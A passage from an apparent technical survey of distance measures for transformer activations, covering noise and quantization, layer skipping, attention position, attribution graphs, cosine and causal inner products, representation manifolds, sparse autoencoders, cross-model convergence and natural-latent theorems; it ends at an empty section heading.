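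When noise is added to a transformer's hidden vectors, how much information seems to survive can depend on both the direction of the noise and the distance an attacker uses to compare vectors. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, added noise to vectors from Mistral-7B and tested whether an attacker could match them to their prompts. When Bell concentrated the noise in 128 chosen directions, an attacker using ordinary straight-line distance succeeded only 7% of the time. The same attacker succeeded 93% to 95% of the time against other shapes of noise that disturbed the model's predictions equally. But an attacker who knew the shape of the noise could discount the noisy directions, and succeeded every time against the 128-direction version.

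Limiting precision has a similar effect. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. No two prompts in the sample collided at 8 bits per number, but 1,713 pairs did at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding a model's weights to 4 bits, but that only changes the function the network computes, whereas rounding the activations merges nearby vectors directly. However, *Information Bottleneck* (2021), an exact analysis of small quantized networks, found that those with many neurons per layer lost no information even at low precision.

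Information may fade with depth under one kind of limit but not the other. An observer with a fixed amount of noise would find prompts easier to tell apart in deep layers, because vectors in the residual stream get longer from layer to layer and prompts move further apart in absolute terms. At full precision, von Strauss found pairs within 0.01 of each other only in early layers. An observer whose errors grow with the largest activation could find prompts harder to tell apart in deep layers. When von Strauss rounded activations in steps proportional to the largest activation in each layer, the steps grew with depth and collisions became more common.

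One can also train a network to select which differences to ignore, rather than set the precision by hand. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses blocks of activations into a limited number of codes before measuring the information they share. This is meant to discard small variations that matter for the exact output but not for the model's plans. The number of codes and the compressor's training determine which variations count as small.

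A third approach leaves the activations alone and limits the observer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, choose a family V of allowed predictors and define

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the set V can achieve, and usable information is the amount H_V falls when the predictor is given X. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. An encrypted message has as much ordinary information about its subject as the plain text, but almost no usable information for a reader who can't decrypt it.

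Usable information can increase with depth. Two coin tosses determine whether the coins match, but a decoder that can only add up weighted inputs can't predict this from the tosses at all. If a layer computes a number that is 1 when the coins match and 0 when they don't, the same decoder can read the full bit from that number. The proof of the Telephone Theorem relies on information never increasing along the chain, so it doesn't apply to usable information.

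For natural abstractions, assuming a limited observer may still be the best fix, because real observers are limited. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power can simulate every cell, but one with less power does better to learn which shapes form and how they move. The shapes are useful summaries even though the rules and the starting grid determine everything. But observers with different limits might need different summaries, so we have to specify how much computation the observer can do.

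A finding that information about the answer peaks at a certain layer also depends on how that information was estimated. *The Generalization Ridge* (2025) finds that information about the next token rises in early layers, peaks in the middle and falls in late ones. If the last position's vector identifies the whole prompt at every layer, the exact amount of information it carries about the next token can't change, so the measured fall must come from a change in the vectors' geometry that affects the estimate.

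### Deleting and swapping layers

Even without a loss of information, depth could be a useful distance if each layer depended mainly on the one before it. Csordás and colleagues summarize several experiments that suggest layers don't depend on each other in this way. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark found that skipping a layer or swapping two adjacent layers does little harm to a model's performance, except near the beginning and end of the network. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although its performance in mathematics fell.

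Because of the residual stream, a layer need not depend on the one before it. If layers 50 and 51 each add a vector that depends only on what was in the stream before layer 50, swapping them gives the same total.

Deleting layers can improve a transformer's accuracy. *TAPIOCA* (2026) examines TALE, a method that removes layers to suit a particular task. Removing them raised the estimated information about the answer at the next layer, which suggests they had been bottlenecks. But TALE also removed layers that had increased this information, so removing bottlenecks can't fully explain the improvement.

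Csordás and colleagues measured how much later layers depend on earlier ones in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time while the model processed school mathematics problems, and recorded how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed these contributions considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but affected the prediction of the next token about as much. The late layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another. Skipping late layers only at earlier tokens barely changed the computation at later tokens, except for the effect of a few layers near the top.

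Some layers built directly on each other, but they weren't always close together. A distance based on these effects would place the early layers in a sequence and many of the late ones at about the same depth. This distance would also depend on what one measures, since the late layers are close to the current prediction but far from future tokens. Most of these measurements used only ten problems, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact layer where it changes.

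Relative depth helps in comparing models. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same fraction of the total depth matched best. The larger model seems to spread similar computations over more layers, so one layer isn't a fixed unit of distance. The result also supports the idea that different networks form similar representations in a similar order, although both models come from the same developer.

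In the pretrained models, neither harder mathematics nor questions with more reasoning steps shifted the computation to later layers. Small models trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, which applies the same layers repeatedly, so its depth is more like the number of times a procedure has run. When trained to predict only the answers, MoEUT solved 63% of multiplication and division problems longer than those in its training data, compared with 48% for a standard transformer.

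Bell changes the residual path differently, using a *split-memory transformer* whose output depends on only a small part of the stream, called the trunk. The rest is free to store other information. Bell calculates how much better noise hides a prompt when its shape is optimized than when it is equal in all directions, with the same estimated harm to predictions. The factor was 20 to 33 in a split-memory model with 90 million parameters and 1.1 to 1.3 in an ordinary model trained with the same budget. The split-memory design helps separate what matters for the next prediction from what identifies the prompt, though the model predicted text somewhat less well than the ordinary one.

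### Token position and influence

Attention can bring information from any earlier position in one step, so all pairs of tokens are one hop apart. The number of tokens between them affects attention only if the network's architecture or learned weights make attention depend on it.

Most current language models represent position with *rotary encodings*, which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. How well a query matches a key depends on the number of tokens between them, but the match doesn't steadily weaken with distance. Different pairs of coordinates rotate at different speeds. If a query and key start out aligned in a pair that turns by 1 radian per token, their match in that pair is −0.99 at a distance of 3 tokens and 0.96 at 6. In a pair that turns by 0.001 radians per token, the match is still 0.995 at 100 tokens and 0.54 at 1,000. A model can therefore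 learn to use some coordinates for nearby words and others for distant ones.

Attention weights are a poor measure of influence as well. The weights a position assigns must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. Many models put much of this weight on the first token, which researchers call an *attention sink*. A position receives each token's value vector multiplied by that token's weight. If the first token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, it contributes a vector of length 0.09. A token 500 places back with a weight of 0.08 and a value vector of length 5 contributes a vector of length 0.4, over four times as long.

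A more direct test is to erase a token's information and see whether the answer changes. Csordás and colleagues did this by replacing the vector at one position and layer with an average vector. In a simple arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and erasing them after that had little effect. By this measure, a number early in the problem was no further from the answer than a later one. The earlier layers had presumably already copied the numbers to the positions where they were needed.

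A token's role in a sentence can matter more than its index. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that methods for finding a network's mechanisms often treat a component as equally relevant at every position. The paper instead divides examples into spans with similar meanings, so the subject of one sentence can correspond to the subject of another even if one is the third token and the other is the tenth. Spans work better than token counts for comparing sentences of different lengths, but a person or a language model has to define them.

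### What remains of a long context

If the last vector identifies the whole prompt, every earlier token leaves some trace in it, though that trace may be too faint to use. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of vectors in Llama 3.2-1B after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 tokens. The entropy rises with text length and then levels off, and it levels off later in deeper layers. The paper's interpretation is that each layer has a limited window, beyond which the model discards or distorts information. The estimate relies on a simplified binary code that can miss fine differences, so this finding doesn't contradict the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues.

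Von Strauss compared prompts of 16 to 512 tokens and found that vectors move less per changed token in longer prompts. This may be partly because the measure divides the distance between two vectors by the number of positions at which the prompts differ. Two unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so making them 32 times as long would reduce the measure to about 1/32 even if their vectors stayed equally far apart. In fact, after adjusting for vector length, von Strauss found that the distances between the closest prompts were fairly stable. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the smallest distance grew over short prompts and then levelled off.

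It also matters which earlier tokens the vector describes. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) divides the information in a model's representations into what the current token explains and what preceding tokens add, using

I(Z; xₜ, xₜ₋₁) = I(Z; xₜ) + I(Z; xₜ₋₁ | xₜ),

where Z is the representation and xₜ the current token. Across 47 models, those that performed better tended to have a smaller share of information about the current token and a larger share about its local context. A good model's vector at a word may therefore describe the surrounding phrase more than the word itself, which makes its token position a less exact guide to what it represents.

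### Steps in an attribution graph

Distance can also be measured in steps of the computation, instead of layers or tokens. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, introduces *attribution graphs* for this purpose. The method replaces a model's feed-forward layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network trained to imitate them using features that are easier to interpret. A feature might be active when the text is about Japan. Each graph describes a single prompt. The graph's edges, according to the documentation of the open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, show the direct effect of each active feature and input token on other features and on the scores of possible next tokens.

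Suppose a prompt asks for the currency of the country that contains Kyoto. The graph might have an edge of strength 0.5 from "Kyoto" to a feature for Japan, one of strength 0.4 from that feature to "yen", and one of strength 0.02 directly from "Kyoto" to "yen". The direct edge puts "Kyoto" one hop from "yen". But if we treat the strengths as probabilities in Brockmann and Helbing's formula for effective distance, the direct edge has length 4.9 and the route through Japan is shorter, at 3.6. Dropping weak edges like the direct one, as researchers do to make graphs readable, would increase the hop distance from one to two.

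The number of steps also depends on the replacement model. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to several later layers at once. If each layer had its own transcoder, a feature for Japan that persists through six layers could appear as six features in a row. "Kyoto" would then look further from "yen", even though the original model's computation is the same.

The replacement is also imperfect. The graph includes *error nodes* for what the transcoder fails to reproduce. These affect later features, but their own causes are unexplained, so a path through one can't be traced back to the prompt. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, an unofficial summary, reports that the largest replacement model chose the same top token as the original on only 50% of prompts. It also reports that the method holds attention patterns fixed. The graph can therefore show what a position received from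 "Kyoto", but not why it attended to "Kyoto". Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the software, says the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

Researchers can use *circuit-tracer* to test a path by changing a feature and observing the output. If replacing the feature for Japan with one for India changes "yen" to "rupee", the path probably does go through the country. This test can confirm that one feature affects another, but it can't show how many steps lie between them, because a different transcoder could divide the same effect into more or fewer features.

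## Distance between activation vectors

Researchers usually compare two activations by the vectors themselves, whichever layers and positions they come from. *Euclidean distance* is the length of the straight line between two vectors,

d(a,b) = √Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²,

and *cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(a,b) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (|a| |b|),

where |a| is the length of a. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. If all vectors have length 1, then d² = 2(1 − cos), so both measures rank neighbours in the same order. Otherwise they can disagree. Let a = (3, 1), b = (3, −1) and c = (5, 6). By Euclidean distance, a is closer to b (2.0 against 5.4), but by cosine similarity it is closer to c (0.85 against 0.80).

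### Rescaling that later weights undo

Suppose the next layer reads these vectors with weights (1, 2), so that a gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. If we divide the second coordinate of every vector by 4 and change the weights to (1, 8), the result stays the same for every vector. But a now has a cosine similarity of 0.986 with b and 0.978 with c, so its nearest neighbour has changed. Clustering also depends on the choice of units, but here the two descriptions provably lead to the same output.

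*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that some recommender systems have this freedom. Such a system learns a vector for each user and each item, and predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products. One common training objective depends only on these predictions, so it doesn't change if a coordinate shrinks in every item vector and grows by the same factor in every user vector. When there are as many coordinates as items, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of zero, while others make some items similar without changing the predictions. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five groups, and found that several reasonable scalings gave very different similarities between items.

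A second common objective penalizes large user vectors and large item vectors separately, which determines the scaling. Steck and colleagues leave open whether that scaling gives the best similarities.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from the training, not the measure. If item vectors must have length 1 throughout training, rescaling their coordinates would normally break that rule. The paper's proof misses some special cases. For example, four items at (±0.71, ±0.71) still have length 1 after the first coordinate is multiplied by 1.22 and the second by 0.71, but the cosine similarity of two items with the same first coordinate rises from 0 to 0.5. The argument does hold when there are many items in varied positions.

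### What a transformer allows

In a transformer, the weights can undo some changes to the activation vectors but not others, because most layers first normalize the vector they read. *RMSNorm*, which the Llama models use, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Rotating every vector in the residual stream doesn't change the root mean square, so the surrounding weights can undo a rotation. Stretching one coordinate changes the root mean square by a different proportion for different vectors, and no fixed weights can undo that.

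GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate. Adding the same number to every coordinate of every vector in the residual stream therefore doesn't change the output, but it does change the angles between vectors. For example, the vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have a cosine similarity of −1. Adding 10 to each coordinate gives (11, 9) and (9, 11), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

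Inside a feed-forward layer with ReLU, doubling a neuron's input doubles its output, so each neuron can have its own scale. Attention allows even more freedom, because its scores depend only on how queries and keys combine. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) work out which changes leave those scores unchanged in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*.

| Where the vector is | Changes that weights can undo | Does cosine similarity survive? |
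|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotations, one common scale | Yes |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Rotations that preserve the average coordinate, one common scale, adding a constant to all coordinates | Only after subtracting the average |
| Feed-forward neurons with ReLU | A separate positive scale for each neuron | No |
| Queries or keys | Any invertible linear map | No |
| Queries or keys with rotary encodings | A separate rotation and scale for each pair of coordinates | No |

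This freedom has practical consequences. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, deletes some of a model's stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues point out that two sets of weights that compute the same function can lead it to delete different tokens. They propose measuring the distance between keys k₁ and k₂ by

d(k₁,k₂)² = average of [q · (k₁ − k₂)]² over the queries q,

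which is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. Any change of weights that preserves the scores also preserves this distance. It follows the same principle as Wentworth's definition of abstraction, since two keys are far apart only if the queries that read them can tell them apart.

Even in the residual stream, a few large coordinates can dominate cosine similarity. Take vectors with 1,000 coordinates, of which 999 are +1 or −1 at random and the last is always 100. Two unrelated vectors have a similarity of about 0.91. If the last coordinate is 100 in one vector and 10 in another, their similarity is only 0.57 even when the other 999 coordinates match exactly. The next layer might hardly use the large coordinate, because RMSNorm can multiply it by a small learned factor. Vectors concentrated in a few directions are called *anisotropic*, and *Anisotropy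 Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives a simple check for whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given text encoder.

### The causal inner product

An *inner product* is a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles. The ordinary one is Σ aᵢbᵢ. Others have the form aᵀMb, where the matrix M weights and mixes the coordinates. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked which one suits the last step of a language model. There, the model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for each possible next token y, and

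P(y) ∝ exp(λ · γ(y)).

Replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Training depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it doesn't determine an inner product.

Park, Choe and Veitch add a requirement of their own, that concepts which can vary independently should be perpendicular. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. Assuming also that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, they arrive at the *causal inner product*,

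⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. Stretching a coordinate increases its variance, and the inverse cancels the stretch. The requirement leaves one free number for each dimension, or 4,096 in the version of LLaMA-2 they tested. They set all of these to 1, and say they have no principle for choosing.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" estimated directions for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 from pairs of words such as "actor" and "actress". For 26 concepts, word pairs left out of the estimate aligned with the direction much better than random pairs did. Under the causal inner product, most independent concepts were nearly perpendicular. The ordinary inner product also worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, but only the causal one worked in Gemma-2B. Adding the male-to-female direction to LLaMA-2's vector for "Long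 live the" made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king".

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the perpendicular directions are not evidence of anything the model has learned. Multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ pushes all token vectors towards being perpendicular, and random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 0.016. Using the same method on Gemma-2B, they found that words for joy looked perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect them to point the opposite way. Categories of random words such as "toaster" and "penguin" also looked perpendicular, as did categories in an untrained model.

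This objection makes perpendicularity a weak test. It doesn't explain why left-out word pairs aligned with their concept's direction. That alignment is better evidence that the directions are real, though not that this inner product is the right one.

### Distance through the output

Another approach is to compare the predictions that two vectors lead to. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, measure how far λ′ is from λ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities. This equals

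A(λ′) − A(λ) − ∇A(λ) · (λ′ − λ), with A(λ) = log Σ exp(λ · γ(y)).

The length of a given step can then depend on where it starts. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the first token's score exceeds the second's by s. Raising s from 0 to 1 changes the first token's probability from 0.50 to 0.73, a divergence of 0.17 bits. Raising s from 5 to 6 changes it from 0.993 to 0.998, a divergence of 0.0035 bits, which is about 49 times smaller.

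To test this geometry, Park, Nief and colleagues tried to change one concept in a model's output while disturbing everything else as little as possible. They compared ordinary straight-line steering with *dual steering*, which follows a path derived from the divergence. Both changed the concept, but dual steering preserved the other probabilities better in Gemma-3-4B and in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches text with images. For instance, when they steered "a photo of one cat" towards "dog" in a straight line, the best match partway along was a picture of a cat and a dog together.

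Arbitrary rescaling does not change a distance of this kind, and the distance is zero exactly when two vectors give the same prediction. But it covers only the final layer and the next token. Csordás and colleagues found that earlier layers also compute information for later tokens, so two activations at zero distance could still affect the rest of the text differently.

### Curved paths between activations

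Activations for related ideas often lie on a *manifold*, a curve or surface that may bend through many dimensions. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, Thursday is three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is when measured along the circle, but only 2.25 times as far in a straight line.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) explains when distance along a manifold matches distance between ideas. The straight-line distance d between two vectors of length 1 satisfies d² = 2(1 − cos). If the cosine similarity of nearby values, such as neighbouring dates, depends only on the distance δ between them and falls as 1 − kδ², then each short step along the manifold has length δ√(2k). Adding up many short steps gives a path whose length is proportional to the distance between the ideas, even if cosine similarity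 behaves irregularly over long distances.

In text embeddings from OpenAI, distances along the manifold for dates had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between the dates, counted around the year. The evidence for colours, arranged by hue, was weaker. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were almost perfectly in order, but the distances between them were not proportional to the number of years. Modell and colleagues got a correlation of 0.99 after replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, 1989 and 1999 are 4.6 times as far apart as 1900 and 1910. A model may well separate recent years more finely, but choosing a new scale after the first one fails makes a good fit easier to get. For the text embeddings, Modell and colleagues also had to keep only the few directions in which the vectors varied most.

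In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) checked distances between activations against the model's own output. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "Which day comes four days after Monday?", then fitted one curve through the activations for each answer and another through the output probabilities. The table gives the correlation between distances along the output curve and two kinds of distance between activations.

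| Task | Along the activation curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Moving an activation along the curve from one day to another made the most likely answer pass through the days in order. Moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that are not neighbours. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model predicting numbers from a bell curve. Steering in a straight line towards a higher average made the predictions spread too widely on the way, while following the manifold kept their shape.

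A model may not rely on a clear shape at the place where researchers find it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line on curved manifolds, and confirmed by intervention that it uses them to decide where to break the line. But on the same kind of task, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that deleting the helix-shaped count representation at one layer did little harm at ordinary line widths but increased errors on wider lines. A model trained to match an ideal helix fit it more closely than one trained on the task itself, but its line breaks were off by 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for the model trained on the task.

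### Sparse autoencoders

Rather than measure distance in the original coordinates, researchers can look for better ones. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions W₁, W₂, … and rewrites each activation as

h ≈ b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

where b is fixed and only a few of the coefficients xᵢ are not zero. Each direction is a feature, like those in a cross-layer transcoder. Two activations are then similar if they have the same active features.

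Autoencoders trained on the same model can find different features, which suggests that these features are not the model's own units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets an autoencoder's initial weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them between seeds. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients (TopK) depended more on the seed than those that use ReLU and penalize large coefficients, even at the same level of sparsity. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that autoencoders can behave alike without having the same features.

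Some of this disagreement arises because autoencoders can describe the same subspace with different features. Suppose certain activations fill a disc in a plane. One autoencoder might describe the plane with a horizontal and a vertical direction, and another with two diagonal ones. No feature of the first has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any feature of the second, but both pairs span the same plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that features that rarely reappeared were concentrated in subspaces that did reappear. This pattern held across seeds, models, layers, dictionary sizes and types of autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare details of wording.

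The size of an autoencoder's dictionary could affect how many features represent a concept, even a stable one, when the concept lies on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues describe families of features that divide the character-count manifold into pieces. A larger dictionary can divide the same curve into more pieces, and Modell and colleagues suspect that this is why one feature in a small autoencoder often becomes several in a larger one. If so, the number of features would reflect the autoencoder's size rather than the number of concepts in the model.

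Autoencoders also depend on a choice of distance, because training usually minimizes the squared Euclidean distance between an activation and its reconstruction. If we divided one coordinate by 4, errors in it would count for a sixteenth as much, and the autoencoder could learn different features.

### Whether different models converge

The natural abstractions hypothesis predicts that different learners arrive at similar summaries. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in design and training data, or some process images and others text.

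We can't compare two models' vectors directly, because they may have different numbers of coordinates. Researchers give both models the same items, such as pictures and their captions, and compare the relations between items. One measure is the fraction of each item's nearest neighbours that the two models share. If the two lists of ten nearest neighbours have four items in common, the overlap is 0.4, whereas chance would give about 0.01 among 1,000 items. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), Huh and colleagues found that better models were more alike only when they used this measure.

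Other measures use all the similarities at once, and their values can rise just because models get bigger. *Linear CKA* compares two models' complete tables of similarities between items, and equals 1 if the tables match up to scale. For two sets of random noise, with n items and p coordinates per item, it is roughly p/(n + p). With 1,000 items, that is 0.09 for 100 coordinates but 0.80 for 4,000.

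Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by randomly shuffling the items to measure the score that unrelated representations would get. After the correction, the convergence that global measures had shown largely disappeared. Agreement about nearest neighbours remained, even between image and text models, but agreement about the distances to those neighbours did not. For example, one model might place cat, dog, car and lorry at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and another at 0, 5, 20 and 22. In both, cat and dog are nearest neighbours, as are car and lorry. But the distance between cat and dog equals the distance between car and lorry in the first model, and is 2.5 times that distance in the second.

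Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the weaker hypothesis that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This still supports natural abstractions, since a concept such as "dog" depends more on the right things being close together than on exact distances. It gives less support to the idea that models agree on how distant concepts relate.

Yao and colleagues argue that a claim of convergence is neither true nor false until we specify which differences to ignore. If we may apply any linear map before comparing, and the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are items, we can normally turn one model's vectors into the other's exactly, whatever the models have learned. If we require equal distances, models of different sizes will almost never agree. Comparing nearest neighbours is stricter than the first test and looser than the second, because rotating the vectors or scaling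 them all equally leaves the neighbours unchanged, but stretching a single coordinate can change them. The result also depends on the items, since two models that agree about photographs of animals may arrange legal documents differently.

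## When different distances give the same abstractions

Comparing nearest neighbours shows whether two models happen to agree. The theory of natural latents gives conditions under which two observers must agree, however differently they work. But it assumes that both observers divide the world into the same parts. Observers who use different distances often choose different parts, and can then arrive at different abstractions without either making a mistake.

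### The uniqueness theorem

In *Natural Latents*, two observers, Alice and Bob, model the same two variables, X₁ and X₂, such as the feeds from two cameras in one room. They predict the feeds identically but explain them with different latent variables. If both latents are natural over the two feeds, each determines the other.

The proof twice applies the theorem linking mediation and redundancy. Alice's latent mediates between the two feeds, and Bob's can be read from either feed, so Alice's determines Bob's. Swapping the roles shows that Bob's also determines Alice's. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares a mediating latent to a pipe that any information found in both feeds must have come through.

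In the approximate version, knowing either latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the other. If every error is 0.01 bits, this bound is 0.03 bits, and two evenly balanced yes-or-no latents would disagree in at most about 3 cases in 1,000. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* notes that the proof also works, almost unchanged, if one measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A version of the theorem therefore applies to individual objects, without probabilities.

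Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice's latent mediates, and she wants a guarantee that any mediating latent Bob might use will determine hers. Bob could use the whole first feed as his latent, because once the first feed is known, the second adds no information about it. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of the first feed. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of the second, so it is a natural latent.

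### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

The theorem assumes that both observers divide the system into the same parts and give those parts the same probabilities. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that a slight difference in the probabilities can lead to very different latents. Suppose a channel carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the channel is broken and produces unrelated noise, while Bob is almost certain that it copies the message perfectly. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits. Yet Alice's natural latent is empty, because she expects the input and output to share almost no information, while Bob's is the entire message.

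A commenter replied that this sensitivity may be desirable, because one decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a subject. They also suggested that a realistic observer would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis. Alice and Bob would then have the same two latents and disagree only about which one applies. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* gives a related condition for agreement. If a latent stays natural however one weights the hypotheses, it is also natural under each hypothesis alone.

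### Authors and topics

Even with identical probabilities, changing the division into parts can change the answer completely. Suppose 100 authors each write one document on each of 100 topics, and we score every document for formality. The scores form a table with a row for each author and a column for each topic:

Xᵢⱼ = Rᵢ + Cⱼ + Nᵢⱼ.

Rᵢ is the effect of the author's habits, Cⱼ is the effect of the topic, and Nᵢⱼ is noise. All are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so each score has variance 3. Two documents by the same author share Rᵢ, so their scores have correlation 1/3. Two documents on the same topic share Cⱼ, so their scores also have correlation 1/3. The scores of documents that differ in both author and topic have correlation 0.

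If "far away" means other topics, we can cut the table into a left and a right half with 50 topics each. Every author appears in both halves, and once we know the author effects, the halves are independent. Each half contains 50 documents by each author, enough to estimate how formal that author is relative to the others with a typical error of 0.14. No topic appears in both halves, so neither half gives any information about the other's topic effects. Under this distance, the abstraction therefore includes the author effects but not the topic effects.

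If "far away" means other authors, we cut the table into a top half and a bottom half, and the two halves share the topic effects instead. We can also test for weak redundancy by treating each of the 10,000 scores as a part and leaving out one at a time. We can then estimate both sets of effects from the remaining 9,999 scores almost as well as from the full table, since the missing score would add only 0.014 bits.

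In the leave-one-out case, we can recover the author and topic effects only up to a constant shift. Adding a constant such as 0.1 to every author effect and subtracting it from every topic effect leaves every score unchanged.

| What counts as far away | Parts | What the parts share |
|---|---|---|
| Other topics | Left and right halves | Author effects |
| Other authors | Top and bottom halves | Topic effects |
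| Other authors and other topics | Opposite quarters | Nothing |
| Any other document | Single scores, leaving one out | Both, up to a shift |

A distance built from the correlations puts documents by the same author exactly as close together as documents on the same topic, because swapping the rows and columns of the table leaves the pattern of correlations unchanged. This distance therefore gives no reason to group the documents by author rather than by topic.

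These results don't contradict the uniqueness theorem, because each concerns different parts. For the left and right halves, any other natural latent must approximately match the author effects. The combined list of author and topic effects also makes those halves independent, so the theorem implies that the list determines the author effects, which it does because it contains them. But the list is not a natural latent over those halves, because the effects of the left half's topics can't be inferred from the right half.

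### Errors that more data cannot remove

Even with one fixed division, the author effects are not an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to “What do Two Variables Share?”* (2026) connects this to two older measures from information theory. *Gács–Körner common information* is the most shared information that two observers can each extract with certainty from their own data. *Wyner common information* is the least information a latent can contain and still explain all the dependence between their data. An exact natural latent exists only if the two measures are equal, and a little noise usually makes them unequal. Suppose Alice and Bob see the same fair coin, but 1% of the time Bob sees an unrelated coin instead. Their mutual information is still 0.955 bits, but the amount they can extract with certainty falls from one bit to zero.

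*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) works out the smallest possible errors for pairs of variables that follow bell curves. It measures redundancy error in the stochastic sense, as what one variable adds about the latent once the other is known. If the two variables have correlation ρ and the latent explains everything they share, at least one of its two redundancy errors must be

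½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits or more.

In the table, the two halves' estimates of an author's relative formality have correlation 0.98, so they share 2.3 bits of information. A latent that explains all of this shared information has an error of at least 0.49 bits. If the latent can leave some of it unexplained, the best balance has mediation and redundancy errors of about 0.20 bits each. As with the coin of unknown bias, more data doesn't reduce these errors. Asking only for a rounded answer, such as whether an author is more formal than average, does reduce them.

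### Conditions for agreement

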